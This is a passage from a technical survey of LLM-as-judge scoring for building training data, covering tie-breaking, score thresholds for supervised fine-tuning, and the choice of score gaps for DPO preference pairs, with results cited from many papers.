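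A better remedy is to use the probabilities behind the score. Suppose the evaluator gives one text an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 9 with probability 0.4, and gives another an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 7 with probability 0.4. The most probable score is 8 for both, but the expected scores (the probability-weighted averages) are 8.4 and 7.6. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared several ways of reading a score and found that taking the most probable one produced the most ties and the lowest accuracy among the methods with discrete scores. In Girrbach and colleagues' experiments, methods based on these probabilities raised average accuracy on pairs by up to five points, but one model trained specifically as an evaluator couldn't follow the prompts they required. The expected score also requires access to token probabilities when the evaluator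 runs, so it can't be calculated later from a log that kept only "8/10".

### The wording of the criteria

Yagubyan gave the two models a reworded prompt with the same meaning, and the preferred answer changed in 5 of 20 cases. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* found much less disruption. It averaged 64 scores per solution under each of three prompts. The prompts shifted the scale, but the rankings correlated above 0.9. The two results are compatible because Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, where a small shift can change the winner, whereas the mathematical solutions probably varied more. Rewording the criteria therefore seems to harm close comparisons and fixed thresholds most.

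Good criteria can also improve reliability with little extra effort. Anand replaced a generic 0-to-5 rubric with the original instructions of MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers. The share of score variance due to real differences between the systems being tested rose from 4.8% to 8.4%. The MT-Bench version also used a 1-to-10 scale and included reference answers for some questions, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped.

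### Scoring one text or comparing two

An evaluator can also read two texts together and name the better one. In Landesberg's study, this reduced GPT-5's ties on 7,000 pairs from 59.8% to 3.9%. Some pairs had tied when scored separately, even though the reference labels favoured one answer. When the direct comparison named a winner in these pairs, it picked the favoured answer 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could evidently detect many differences that its scores didn't show.

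Direct comparisons also produce winners when answers are equally good. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models as judges of answers that followed instructions equally well but differed in style. Separate scores correctly tied in 85% to 93% of cases, while direct comparisons tied in only 2% to 7%. In another test, rewriting the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering reversed about 35% of direct comparisons but only 9% of the preferences implied by separate scores.

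The order of the answers also affects comparisons. In Anand's experiment, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Comparisons are therefore most useful when the texts really differ and each pair is shown in both orders. They also require extra calls, because a scoring pipeline's logs contain only separate scores.

### Averaging and thinning in practice

Yuan and colleagues had a model score its own answers from 0 to 5. They sampled three scores for each answer and averaged them, which reduces random error and makes ties less likely, since the average of three whole-number scores can take 16 values instead of six. They discarded any pair of answers that still tied. They taught the model to score with a separate training set, and removed some of its many examples with a score of 4 because the model could otherwise have learned to do well by giving that score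 most of the time.

This kind of thinning suits data for training a model to score texts. It doesn't make the scores more accurate, and a dataset for training a model to write doesn't need equal numbers of good and bad texts.

### Ratings from a written critique

Stranges and Yang (2026), in *What Is Missing*, tried to avoid ties by computing the rating from a written critique instead of asking for a number. Their evaluator wrote one or two sentences on what an answer lacked. A separate model converted the answer and the critique into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the cosine of the angle between the vectors was the rating. A critique that closely resembled the answer produced a high rating, on the theory that little was missing from the answer. An answer with no critique got the maximum. The evaluator also gave a direct score from 1 to 10 in the same reply, so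 both kinds of rating covered the same texts.

Direct scores clustered at 7 and 8, and 42.78% of answer pairs tied. With critique-based ratings, 2.00% tied, and the average gap between two answers rose from 0.928 to 1.396 points. DPO can't learn from a tied pair, so this made most of the tied pairs usable for training.

However, fewer ties and larger gaps don't show that the higher-rated answers are better. Random numbers between 1 and 10 would almost never tie, and their average gap would be 3. The larger average gap also seems to come entirely from breaking ties. If the averages include tied pairs, the average gap among untied pairs was about 1.6 points for direct scores and 1.4 for critique-based ratings. In one of the study's examples, the prompt asked for a sea snake that can stay in fire, and both methods preferred an answer that invented a fire-resistant snake to one that gave only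 a species name. In another, the whole critique was the word "wim", the method's abbreviation, and it still produced a rating of 5.34.

The results of training on the labels are a better test. Stranges and Yang trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with an online form of DPO, in which the current model writes new answers throughout training. They compared two evaluators for the critiques, a frozen copy of the starting model and the model being trained, which changed with every update. GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's on 1,000 prompts.

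| Source of labels | Fall in DPO loss | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.0011 | 49.9% |
| Direct scores | 0.0020 | 50.1% |
| Critiques, updated evaluator | 0.0033 | 51.3% |
| Critiques, frozen evaluator | 0.0059 | 52.0% |

Training with the frozen evaluator gave a higher win rate, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With 1,000 prompts the standard error is about 1.6 points, more than twice the difference between the two evaluators. The trained models also did no better than the starting model on four standard benchmarks. Loss fell further with the frozen evaluator, which shows that the model fitted its labels more easily, not that the labels were better. Stranges and Yang suggest that an evaluator that changes during training gives the model a moving target. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't settle the question. Freezing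 the evaluator also keeps early and late scores comparable.

### Training a model to predict its score

Another approach is to train the evaluator. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, taught a model to predict the scores an outside judge would give its answers. The model, Qwen3-4B-Base, writes an answer and then rates it from 0 to 9 on each of five qualities: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. GPT-5.4 scores the same answer on the same qualities, and its scores are the training target. The model is therefore trained on a stronger model's judgement, even though it rates its own work.

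The method alternates between two phases. In the reinforcement learning phase, the model earns a reward for good answers and accurate predictions:

$$r = 0.7\,Q + 0.3\left(1 - \frac{\text{MAE}}{9}\right)^2$$

$Q$ is the judge's average score for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, divided by 9. MAE is the model's average absolute error over all five predictions. If the judge's three scores average 7 and the predictions are off by one point on average, the reward is $0.7 \times 0.778 + 0.3 \times 0.790 = 0.78$. A malformed score block gets a reward of −1, however good the answer. Because the accuracy term is squared, each further point of error lowers the reward by less than the one before, although Zhang and colleagues squared it to penalize large errors more heavily. An error of one point still lowers the reward more than it would without the square.

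The second phase is supervised fine-tuning on the answers from the first. The researchers replace the model's predicted scores with the judge's and apply the loss only to the tokens in the score block. This gives the model five correct scores to learn from, whereas the reward combines everything into one number. Applying the loss to the full text would also train the model to reproduce the answers, including the low-scoring ones deliberately kept in the training set. The set draws evenly from five score ranges for each quality, because middling scores would otherwise dominate and the model would learn little about very good or very bad answers.

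The same weights produce both answers and scores, so the restriction doesn't guarantee that the answers stay the same, but it does seem to protect them. Removing it lowered answer quality on all four test sets. Replacing the even sampling with random sampling barely affected quality but made the predictions less accurate.

Before any training, the model predicted the judge's scores on HelpSteer2, a set of rated answers, with a calibration of 0.632 when given a few examples in the prompt. Calibration here is the squared term in the reward, so 1 is perfect, and 0.632 means an average error of roughly 1.8 points. After 15 cycles on 160 different prompts, calibration reached 0.731, or an error of about 1.3 points. Reinforcement learning alone reached 0.675 with about 5,000 prompts. The judge's average rating of the answers also rose, from 0.644 to 0.704 on a scale from 0 to 1.

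The gains persisted on Llama 3 8B and when Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite replaced GPT-5.4 as the judge at test time. That makes it less likely that the model had learned only GPT-5.4's peculiarities. But Zhang and colleagues ran each condition once. They also used no human ratings, so any bias common to all three judges would count as accuracy in their results.

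## Choosing fine-tuning examples by a score threshold

A higher score threshold should let fewer bad texts into the SFT training set. It also leaves fewer examples and changes which requests, lengths and styles they represent.

### The filtered distribution

Suppose a writer answers a certain request in one of four ways, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and only the first and third answers reach the threshold. Deleting the other two and rescaling the rest to add up to one gives the first answer a probability of 0.67 and the third 0.33. The first is still twice as likely as the third. SFT on passing texts aims at this filtered distribution:

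$$p(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,v(y)}{Z}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the original model's probability of writing text $y$ for the prompt, $v(y)$ is 1 if the text passes and 0 if it fails, and $Z$ is the pass rate, which is 0.6 in the example. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) shows that fine-tuning on filtered samples has this target. This target is also the closest to the original model of all the distributions that contain only passing texts.

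"Closest" refers to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of two distributions' probabilities over texts drawn from the first. For a passing text, the ratio $p(y)/\pi(y)$ is always $1/Z$, so the average is easy to work out:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)}\right] = \log\frac{1}{Z} = -\log Z$$

*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same derivation. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) used the pass rate to bound how much filtering can raise a model's loss per token.

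On average, $-\log Z$ is the amount by which the loss on a passing text can fall before the model matches the target. It is 0.11 for a prompt with a 90% pass rate, 0.69 at 50% and 3.0 at 5%. Over a 40-token notice, 0.11 is less than 0.003 per token, so the model can learn little from the 90% prompt, however many passing texts are in the log. The possible fall per passing text is about 28 times as large for the 5% prompt, but the writer needs 20 drafts on average to produce one. Multiplying $-\log Z$ by the pass rate gives the possible fall in loss per draft, which is 0.09 at 90% and 0.15 at 5%. It peaks at 0.37 when the pass rate is 37%, so for a fixed number of drafts, the model can learn most from prompts of middling difficulty.

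The derivation applies to first drafts. A revision also draws on the draft and comments, so it may be one the model would rarely write from the request alone.

Training won't reach the target exactly. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a method for fine-tuning reasoning models on their own filtered answers, works out how close is enough to improve the pass rate. If the target's remaining divergence from the trained model is $\delta$, the trained model passes the filter with a probability of at least $e^{-\delta}$. This is higher than the pass rate before training, $Z$, whenever $\delta$ is below $-\log Z$. For example, a remaining divergence of 1 guarantees a pass rate of at least 37%, which is a large improvement if the model started at 5% but doesn't guarantee any improvement if it started at 90%.

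A related argument connects SFT to reinforcement learning. Let $u$ be the trained model's probability for a text divided by the original model's. The new pass rate is at least the average of $u\,v$ over texts from the original model, and since $u \geq 1 + \log u$ for any positive $u$,

$$\text{new pass rate} \;\geq\; Z\,\bigl(1 + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\log u(y)]\bigr)$$

SFT raises the average on the right-hand side, which raises the lower bound on the pass rate. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, use this bound to explain why this simple method often works well, and *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) spells out the proof. The bound is loosest for prompts with a low initial pass rate. A model that matched the filtered distribution perfectly would always pass, but for a prompt that started at 5%, the formula guarantees only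 20%.

### Purity and volume

These results are about passing the filter, but the operator wants good texts. A real evaluator passes some bad texts and fails some good ones. Suppose 60% of the texts in a log are good, and the evaluator passes 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 texts, 540 good and 120 bad ones pass, so the operator keeps 66% of the data, and 82% of that is good. A stricter threshold might pass 50% of the good texts and 5% of the bad ones. The operator would then keep 300 good texts and 20 bad ones, which is 32% of the data, and 94% of that is good. The stricter threshold removes another 100 bad texts, but also another 240 good ones.

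The outcome also depends on what share of the texts were good to begin with. The table shows the same two thresholds applied to a group of hard requests where only 10% of the texts are good.

| Good texts in the log | Threshold | Share kept | Good texts among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Lenient | 66% | 82% |
| 60% | Strict | 32% | 94% |
| 10% | Lenient | 36% | 25% |
| 10% | Strict | 9.5% | 53% |

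On the hard requests, nearly half the examples that pass even the strict threshold are bad. So the examples that could change the model most are also the most likely to have passed by the evaluator's mistake. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, calls filter quality a critical bottleneck for this kind of self-improvement and warns that a model that both writes and judges the examples may amplify its own biases.

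Which threshold trains the better model depends on how much a bad example hurts and how much an extra good one helps, which only experiments can measure.

### Instruction backtranslation

In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, an influential early experiment, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model grade its own candidate training data. They started with 3,200 human-written examples and about 502,000 passages from web pages. They trained one LLaMA model to predict an instruction that each passage would answer. A second model, fine-tuned only on the human examples, then rated each instruction-passage pair on a five-point scale. After training on the highest-rated pairs, the improved model rated all the pairs again to select the final training set.

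The full set had 502,133 pairs. A threshold of 4 kept 195,043, and a threshold of 4.5 kept 41,821. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on growing samples from each set and measured how often its answers beat those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. More data brought no improvement when the pairs were unfiltered. With either filtered set, performance rose steadily as the data grew, so filtering was worthwhile here even at the threshold that discarded more than 90% of the pairs.

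The ratings that produced this result were poor. An expert labelled 250 pairs and judged 20% of them good. Only 44% of the first model's selections were good, and it found only 9% of the good pairs, which implies that it also selected 3% of the bad ones. For the improved model, 52% of selections were good and it found 44% of the good pairs, which implies that it selected 10% of the bad ones. GPT-4 did far better, with 88% of its selections good and 92% of the good pairs found. Fine-tuning on just 100 examples gave a win rate of 35.7% when the first model chose them, 37.7% when the improved model did and 41.0% when GPT-4 did. The standard errors were about 3 points, so the improved model's small lead over the first could be chance. An evaluator that makes many errors can still be useful if the share of good examples among its selections is well above the starting 20%.

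However, the model wrote only the instructions, and people wrote the passages it learned to produce. The experiment therefore supports letting a model select its training data, but doesn't test whether a model can learn from its own writing. The web passages also varied widely in quality, so the filter had more poor text to remove than it would have had among drafts by one writer.

*Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2024) added a step in which Llama 2 70B Chat rewrote the web passages as better answers. The paper compared filtering and rewriting on training sets of equal size, with GPT-4 judging the results against text-davinci-003.

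| Treatment of the web passages | Win rate, 7B model (12,800 examples) | Win rate, 70B model (51,200 examples) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered only | 71.7% | 87.4% |
| Rewritten only | 73.4% | 90.5% |
| Filtered, then rewritten | 74.4% | 91.7% |

Rewriting helped more than filtering, and combining them helped most. A write-and-revise pipeline already does both. But for the 7B model, the rewriter was ten times larger than the model being trained, so part of the gain from rewriting came from using a stronger model.

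### Thresholds on a model's own outputs

In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) had a translation model write many translations of each sentence, scored them, and fine-tuned the model on those above a threshold. They then raised the threshold and trained again on the same batch, using values such as 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each step used fewer but better translations, and a lower learning rate because language models quickly overfit to small datasets.

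On German-to-English translation, the starting model's average reward was 70.9 out of 100. Training on the whole batch without a threshold raised it to 71.9, and four steps with increasing thresholds raised it to 77.8, so nearly all the gain came from the selection. The scores came from Metric X, a separate reward model trained on human judgements, so these gains don't show what a model could achieve with its own scores. They also overstate the improvement in quality. Human raters preferred every ReST variant to the starting model, but their ranking of the variants differed from the reward model's. The reward model's scores became less reliable as training moved the translation model away from its original behaviour.

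Later methods use the filter differently. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplifies ReST's filter to a pass-or-fail check for mathematics and programming. *ReST-RL* (2025) uses the filter to select promising beginnings of solutions. The current model then writes new continuations and learns from them by reinforcement learning, instead of imitating the old continuations.

Zhang, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus*, provide a more direct test of a threshold without a stronger judge. Their method, ConSelf, has a model write 15 programs for each problem, runs them all on the same inputs and groups those that produce identical outputs. It doesn't know which outputs are correct. The measure of disagreement is the entropy of the groups:

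$$H = -\sum_j f_j \log f_j$$

where $f_j$ is the share of programs in group $j$. If 12 programs agree and the other three each do something different, $H$ is 0.72. If all 15 differ, it is 2.71. ConSelf rescales these values to run from 0 to 1 and drops problems above a threshold, where the model seems to be guessing. It also drops problems with no disagreement at all, because the model has either mastered them or keeps making the same mistake.

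Zhang and colleagues varied the threshold for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, training it on preference pairs that each contained a more typical and a less typical program. Checking the pairs against the hidden correct answers showed that, as the filter tightened, the share with a correct program chosen over a wrong one rose from about 15% to over 60%. But the number of such pairs fell, and the trained model did best at a middle threshold of 0.3. Stricter filters produced a worse model despite the purer data, as the trade-off between purity and volume would predict.

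Fine-tuning with a score threshold chosen for each of three models raised average scores by 2.7% to 4.0% relative to the untrained model. For DeepSeek-Coder, the filter reduced the number of training pairs from 46,734 to 6,372. SFT on the most typical program for every problem, without filtering, made all three models 2.3% to 6.8% worse.

ConSelf filters whole problems by how closely programs' outputs agree. Essays have no outputs to compare, so this method doesn't transfer directly to a writing pipeline, which filters single texts by a score. It still seems risky to assume that the highest threshold is best. An operator could train a model at each of two or three thresholds and compare them on requests kept out of training.

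### Side effects of a threshold

When pass rates differ widely, the skew towards easy requests can be much stronger than in the example of 10,000 runs. If half the requests in a log pass 90% of the time and the other half 10%, the easy half supplies 90% of the examples. The model has the least to learn from these examples, at 0.11 per text against 2.3 for the hard ones. A stricter threshold can make the imbalance worse if hard requests almost never reach it.

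Thresholds can also unintentionally change the mix of requests. In the backtranslation experiment, the average instruction had 352 characters in the full set, 206 at a threshold of 4 and 115 at 4.5. The average passage rose from 1,722 characters in the full set to 1,985 at a threshold of 4, then fell to 1,663 at 4.5. Shorter instructions may have suited that experiment, since the human-written ones averaged 148 characters. An operator whose users send long, detailed requests would have more reason to worry about losing longer instructions.

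A score threshold can also select for style. Suppose a model opens half its letters formally and half plainly, and the two kinds are equally good. If the evaluator passes 80% of the formal letters and 40% of the plain ones, two thirds of the training examples will be formal. The model would learn the evaluator's preference for formal openings as readily as any real improvement, and further rounds of training could strengthen it.

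The training method is a second cause of lost variety. Kruszewski and colleagues point out that the filtered distribution $p$ keeps every passing text the original model could write, in the same proportions, so a method that fits it well should lose little variety among good answers. SFT minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which becomes large if the trained model $\pi_\theta$ gives too little probability to any kind of passing text. Standard reinforcement learning effectively minimises the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,p)$, which lets the model concentrate on a few kinds of passing text.

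They tested this on mathematical proofs, which a computer can check. The starting model solved 55.3% of problems in one attempt and 86.5% in at least one of 256 attempts. Reinforcement learning with GRPO, a widely used algorithm, raised the first figure to 70.0% but lowered the second to 81.0%. The model had become more reliable but could no longer find some of the rarer proofs. Training with the direction of the divergence that SFT uses raised the first figure less, to 61.8%, but also raised the second, to 88.0%.

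That version kept drawing new samples throughout training. SFT on a log instead reuses a fixed set and can overfit to it, as Kruszewski and colleagues note. A log often has just one passing text per request, and repeated training on that text will probably teach the model to reproduce it rather than the range of answers that would have passed.

### Thresholds, caps and human data

Setting a separate threshold for each request can counter the drift towards easy requests. Landesberg found that a high score may reflect the prompt as much as the answer, so a single threshold for the whole log partly selects prompts instead of answers. With many drafts per request, the operator can keep the best one or two for each. With only one or two drafts, the operator can group similar requests and keep, for example, the top 30% of each group. RAFT, a method that Gulcehre and colleagues compare with ReST,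 similarly sets its threshold at a fixed quantile of the current scores. A relative threshold keeps some drafts even when all of them are bad, so the operator also needs a minimum score.

A cap limits how much any one kind of request contributes. *ReGenesis* (2024), a method for training models on their own reasoning, randomly selects correct solutions to keep, up to a fixed number per question. If no solution is correct, it uses the right answer as a hint for planning but hides it when the model writes the final solution. Hiding the answer makes it harder for the model to reach it by bad reasoning. Writing tasks usually have no right answer to use as a hint, so an operator might ask a person to write examples for requests whose outputs never pass the threshold.

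*STAR-1* (2025), a set of 1,000 safety examples unrelated to the earlier *STaR*, combines score filtering with balancing. GPT-4o rated answers written by another model, and a second filter kept the selected examples spread across eight safety categories and 18 data sources. The judge and the writer were both outside models, but the balancing step would work equally well on a pipeline's own log. A letter-writing service, for example, could set a minimum number of examples for each of complaints, apologies and invitations.

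Human-written examples can correct a shift that the evaluator doesn't detect. ReST kept the original human translations in its training data to stop the model from drifting too far, a risk that grows over many rounds. In the backtranslation experiment, training on the filtered web pairs alone worked no better than training on human examples alone, but training on both worked much better than human examples alone. Li and colleagues also gave the examples from each source a different system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the request). This raised the win rate from 60.0% to 66.5% when they used both prompts together at test time, though the gain is only suggestive because the standard errors were about 3 points.

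### The texts that SFT discards

In the example of 10,000 runs, only 7,900 of the 16,000 drafts and revisions passed, so SFT would ignore more than half of what the operator paid to generate and score. The discarded texts show which mistakes the writer makes most often, and the evaluator's comments may explain them. SFT makes these mistakes less likely only indirectly. Raising the probability of some texts must lower the probability of others, but SFT doesn't direct that reduction at the bad texts in particular.

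*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes SFT as reward-weighted training with the negative examples removed, and explains that removing them keeps training stable. Training can raise a good text's probability only as far as 1, but it can lower a bad text's log-probability without limit, so a method that simply pushes it down can ruin the model.

Weighting each passing text's loss by its score would make a 10 count for more than an 8, and Qin and Springenberg extend their version of SFT to graded scores of this kind. But a single score can easily be off by a point, so finer weights would partly reward luck. With only one evaluator call per text, a pass-or-fail threshold may lose little by comparison. Discarding texts just below the threshold is a greater loss, because a draft that scored 7 may be nearly as good as one that scored 8, or better.

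## Building preference pairs and choosing the score gap

A draft that scores 7 when the threshold is 8 can't be used for SFT, but it can be used for DPO if the log contains a better or worse answer to the same request. The builder then has to decide which answers to pair and how far apart their scores must be.

### The standard rule

The usual method is to sample several answers to each request from the model being trained, score them, and mark the highest-scored answer as chosen and the lowest-scored as rejected. If those two scores are equal, the request gives no pair. Yuan and colleagues applied this max-min rule using the model's own scores. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used it to train models to reword harsh explanations of bad events, a technique from cognitive therapy. A frozen model wrote several versions of each explanation, and an evaluator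 model scored each version from 1 to 5 on four criteria, including coherence and constructive coping.

Whole-number scores complicate the rule because answers can tie. If five answers score 6, 7, 8, 8 and 8, the rejected answer is clear, but three answers tie for chosen. The builder can pick one of the three at random or use three more evaluator calls to rescore them. Adding up scores on several criteria makes ties rarer, since four scores from 1 to 5 have 17 possible totals.

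One pair per request is the safer default. Five answers form ten possible pairs, and the builder could keep every pair whose scores differ by enough. That produces more rows, but from the same five texts, and it gives more weight to requests whose answers vary widely in score.

### How often a gap points the right way

How often random error puts two answers in the wrong order depends on the size of the gap. Suppose, as before, that a score is quality plus random noise, and that each has a variance of 1 among answers to the same request. The difference in quality between two random answers then has a variance of 2, and so does the difference in noise. If one answer scores $d$ points higher, the best estimate is therefore that half the gap is real. The uncertainty around that estimate has a standard deviation of 1, so the chance that the higher-scored answer really is better is

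$$P(\text{right order}) = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the normal distribution function, the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. The table applies this to random pairs of answers. For a minimum gap of $d$, the average in the last column works out at $(1+\Phi(d/2))/2$.

| Minimum gap | Pairs kept | Right order at exactly this gap | Right order among all pairs kept |
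|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 1 point | 62% | 69% | 85% |
| 2 points | 32% | 84% | 92% |
| 3 points | 13% | 93% | 97% |

Without a minimum score gap, 1,000 pairs would include 250 in the wrong order. Requiring a gap of at least two points reduces those to about 25, but it also reduces the correctly ordered pairs from 750 to about 292. Using a score threshold for SFT involves the same tradeoff between data quality and quantity.

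Averaging three ratings per answer improves the trade-off between ordering pairs correctly and keeping enough of them. The noise variance falls to a third, and the chance of ordering a pair correctly at a one-point gap rises from 69% to about 86%. That is slightly better than a two-point gap between single ratings, and more pairs would qualify, about 54% against 32%.

For other variances, the formula is

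$$P(\text{right order}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\sigma_q\, d}{\sigma_e\sqrt{2(\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2)}}\right)$$

If the noise variance is 0.36, as Yagubyan measured, and the variance in quality among drafts for one request is only 0.2, the higher-scoring draft is better 76% of the time when the gap is one point and 92% of the time when it is two. However, only about 6% of pairs would have a two-point gap. No single minimum gap therefore suits every log. An operator can estimate both variances by having the evaluator rescore a few hundred texts. The variance between repeated scores of one text gives $\sigma_e^2$, and subtracting this from the variance of single scores within a request gives $\sigma_q^2$.

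The formula covers random noise only, not biases such as a preference for long answers.

### Where the widest gap stops helping

Wider gaps may be more reliable, and one way to widen them is to sample hundreds of answers and pair the highest-scored with the lowest-scored. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Finding the Sweet Spot* on four models: instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and base versions of both that they first fine-tuned themselves. They sampled up to 400 answers per prompt and scored them with ArmoRM, a separate reward model. Their main measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which is the share of 805 prompts on which a GPT-4 judge prefers the model's answer to one from GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted to remove the advantage of longer answers.

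Larger pools did not help the max-min rule. Training on max-min pairs raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's win rate from 23.75% to 45.23% with 5 answers per prompt and 46.88% with 20, but only to 42.98% with 60 and 42.01% with 400. The Mistral models also eventually declined as the pool grew, and the base Llama model's results fluctuated without a clear improvement.

Xiao and colleagues then drew 200 answers per prompt and calculated the mean and standard deviation (SD) of each prompt's scores. They picked seven answers: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those with scores closest to the mean and to one and two SDs on either side of it. They built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairings and trained all four models on each dataset, which produced 84 trained models.

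In most cases, the best pairing took the chosen answer from two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected answer from two below. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, this gave 48.18%, about 3 points more than max-min with five answers and 5 points more than max-min with the large pool. A narrower pairing, with the rejected answer one standard deviation above the mean, gave only 34.63%. None of the 21 pairings left a model worse than before training.

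A partial repeat with 400 answers per prompt shows the pattern in more detail. The figures are length-controlled win rates for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Rejected answer | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: mean + 2 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.01% | 39.35% |
| Mean − 2 SD | 49.09% | 50.71% |
| Mean − 1 SD | 48.27% | 48.41% |
| Mean | 48.21% | 46.79% |
| Mean + 1 SD | 42.32% | 35.15% |
| Mean + 2 SD | 28.42% | – |

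When the chosen answer is the highest-scored one, taking the rejected answer from anywhere between the mean score and two standard deviations below the mean has almost no effect on results. Results suffer only when the rejected answer scores nearly as high as the chosen one or is the lowest-scored of hundreds.

The training loss was lowest for max-min pairs, so the model easily learned to tell these answers apart, but it didn't become much better. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on outliers. They argue mathematically that a very wide reward gap saturates the DPO loss, but their argument puts the reward model's scores into a loss that doesn't contain them. A simpler explanation seems more likely, which is that the model gains little by learning to avoid the worst of 400 answers because it writes one that bad only about once in 400 attempts. Such an answer may also be bad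 in ways that ordinary weak answers are not.

The best pairing's 3-point lead is less certain than the 7-point loss from using the lowest-scored of 400 answers. The SimPO paper, which introduced a variant of DPO, had earlier reported 48.2% for DPO on the same model with max-min pairs from five answers. Xiao and colleagues got 45.23% from their own version of that recipe. That difference between implementations is as large as the best pairing's lead. The 7-point loss is better evidence because it comes from one implementation.

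### What carries over to a small pipeline

ArmoRM gives continuous scores, which almost never tie, and 200 of them are enough to estimate a prompt's mean and SD quite precisely. A pipeline with two to five texts per request and whole-number scores will produce ties and can't estimate the mean or SD well. This matters little, because the lowest of five answers is rarely an extreme outlier. Xiao and colleagues recommend using the lowest-scoring of five random answers as the rejected one, however many candidates there are for the chosen answer. They describe it as a stand-in for the answer two SDs below the mean. On a normal distribution it would average only about 1.2 SDs below, but their results show that this difference has little effect.

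The number of answers matters more. Xiao and colleagues also trained all four models on max-min pairs from just two answers per prompt.

| Model | Before training | Best and worst of 2 | Best and worst of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 7.50% | 10.69% | 16.58% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 6.90% | 15.12% | 16.03% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 23.75% | 31.86% | 45.23% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.63% | 21.97% | 30.96% |

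Three more answers per prompt added 1 to 13 points. With five answers instead of two, the best is likely to be better and the gap between best and worst wider. If scores within a request have an SD of one point, two answers differ by 1.1 points on average, and the best and worst of five differ by 2.3. A minimum gap of two points would discard about five in six requests with two answers but keep more than half of those with five, so drawing extra drafts for a sample of requests is probably a better use of money than refining the pairing rule. Many logs hold only a draft and its revision. These pairs raise further problems because the writer produced the two texts from different prompts.

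The sizes of these gains don't carry over to self-scoring. Xiao and colleagues note that their method assumes a strong reward model, and a language model that scores its own answers would put more pairs in the wrong order.

### Better answers or bigger differences

Max-min pairing from a larger set of answers both improves the chosen answer and widens the score gap, so it can't show which of the two helps. Researchers disagree. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, conclude that the quality of the chosen answer matters most. They started with the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model as it was before preference training. For each prompt, they collected five answers, mostly from public datasets, and ranked them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model. The table gives length-controlled win rates after training on about 41,600 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference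 dataset. The rate before training was 12.7%.

| Chosen | Rejected | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Replacing the worst rejected answer with a high-ranked one lowered the win rate by 2.9 points, and replacing the best chosen answer with a low-ranked one lowered it by 10.7. But a worse chosen answer also narrows the score gap, so Pan and colleagues built more datasets to separate the two effects. When they used better chosen answers and kept the gap about the same, the win rate rose by 7.1 and 8.7 points in two comparisons. When they kept the chosen answers identical and widened the gap by using worse rejected ones, it rose by only 0.8 and 1.4 points. In the first of these two wider-gap comparisons, the average gap more than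 tripled, from 1.34 to 4.51 on the reward model's scale.

SFT on the best answers alone achieved 35.8%, almost as much as DPO, so most of the improvement evidently came from imitating good answers. The model had not written those answers, so they could teach it things it didn't know, whereas a writer trained on its own best drafts has no outside source to learn from.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that the difference between two answers can teach a model even when both are worse than what it already writes. They first demonstrated this by counting bold section headings in answers from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which averaged 5.9 per answer before further training. SFT on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs where an answer with three headings beat one with two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a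 heading, because the model had learned to add headings rather than to write three. Reversing the labels reduced the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

They then tried to improve general quality, starting from the same Tülu model that Pan and colleagues used. For each of 271,000 prompts, the chosen answer came from Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The researchers assumed that the larger model's answer was better, so they didn't use an evaluator to score the answers. GPT-4o's judgments later matched 80.5% of these labels.

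| Training data for Tülu 3 8B | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B answers over 0.5B answers | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B answers over 1B answers | 61.1 |
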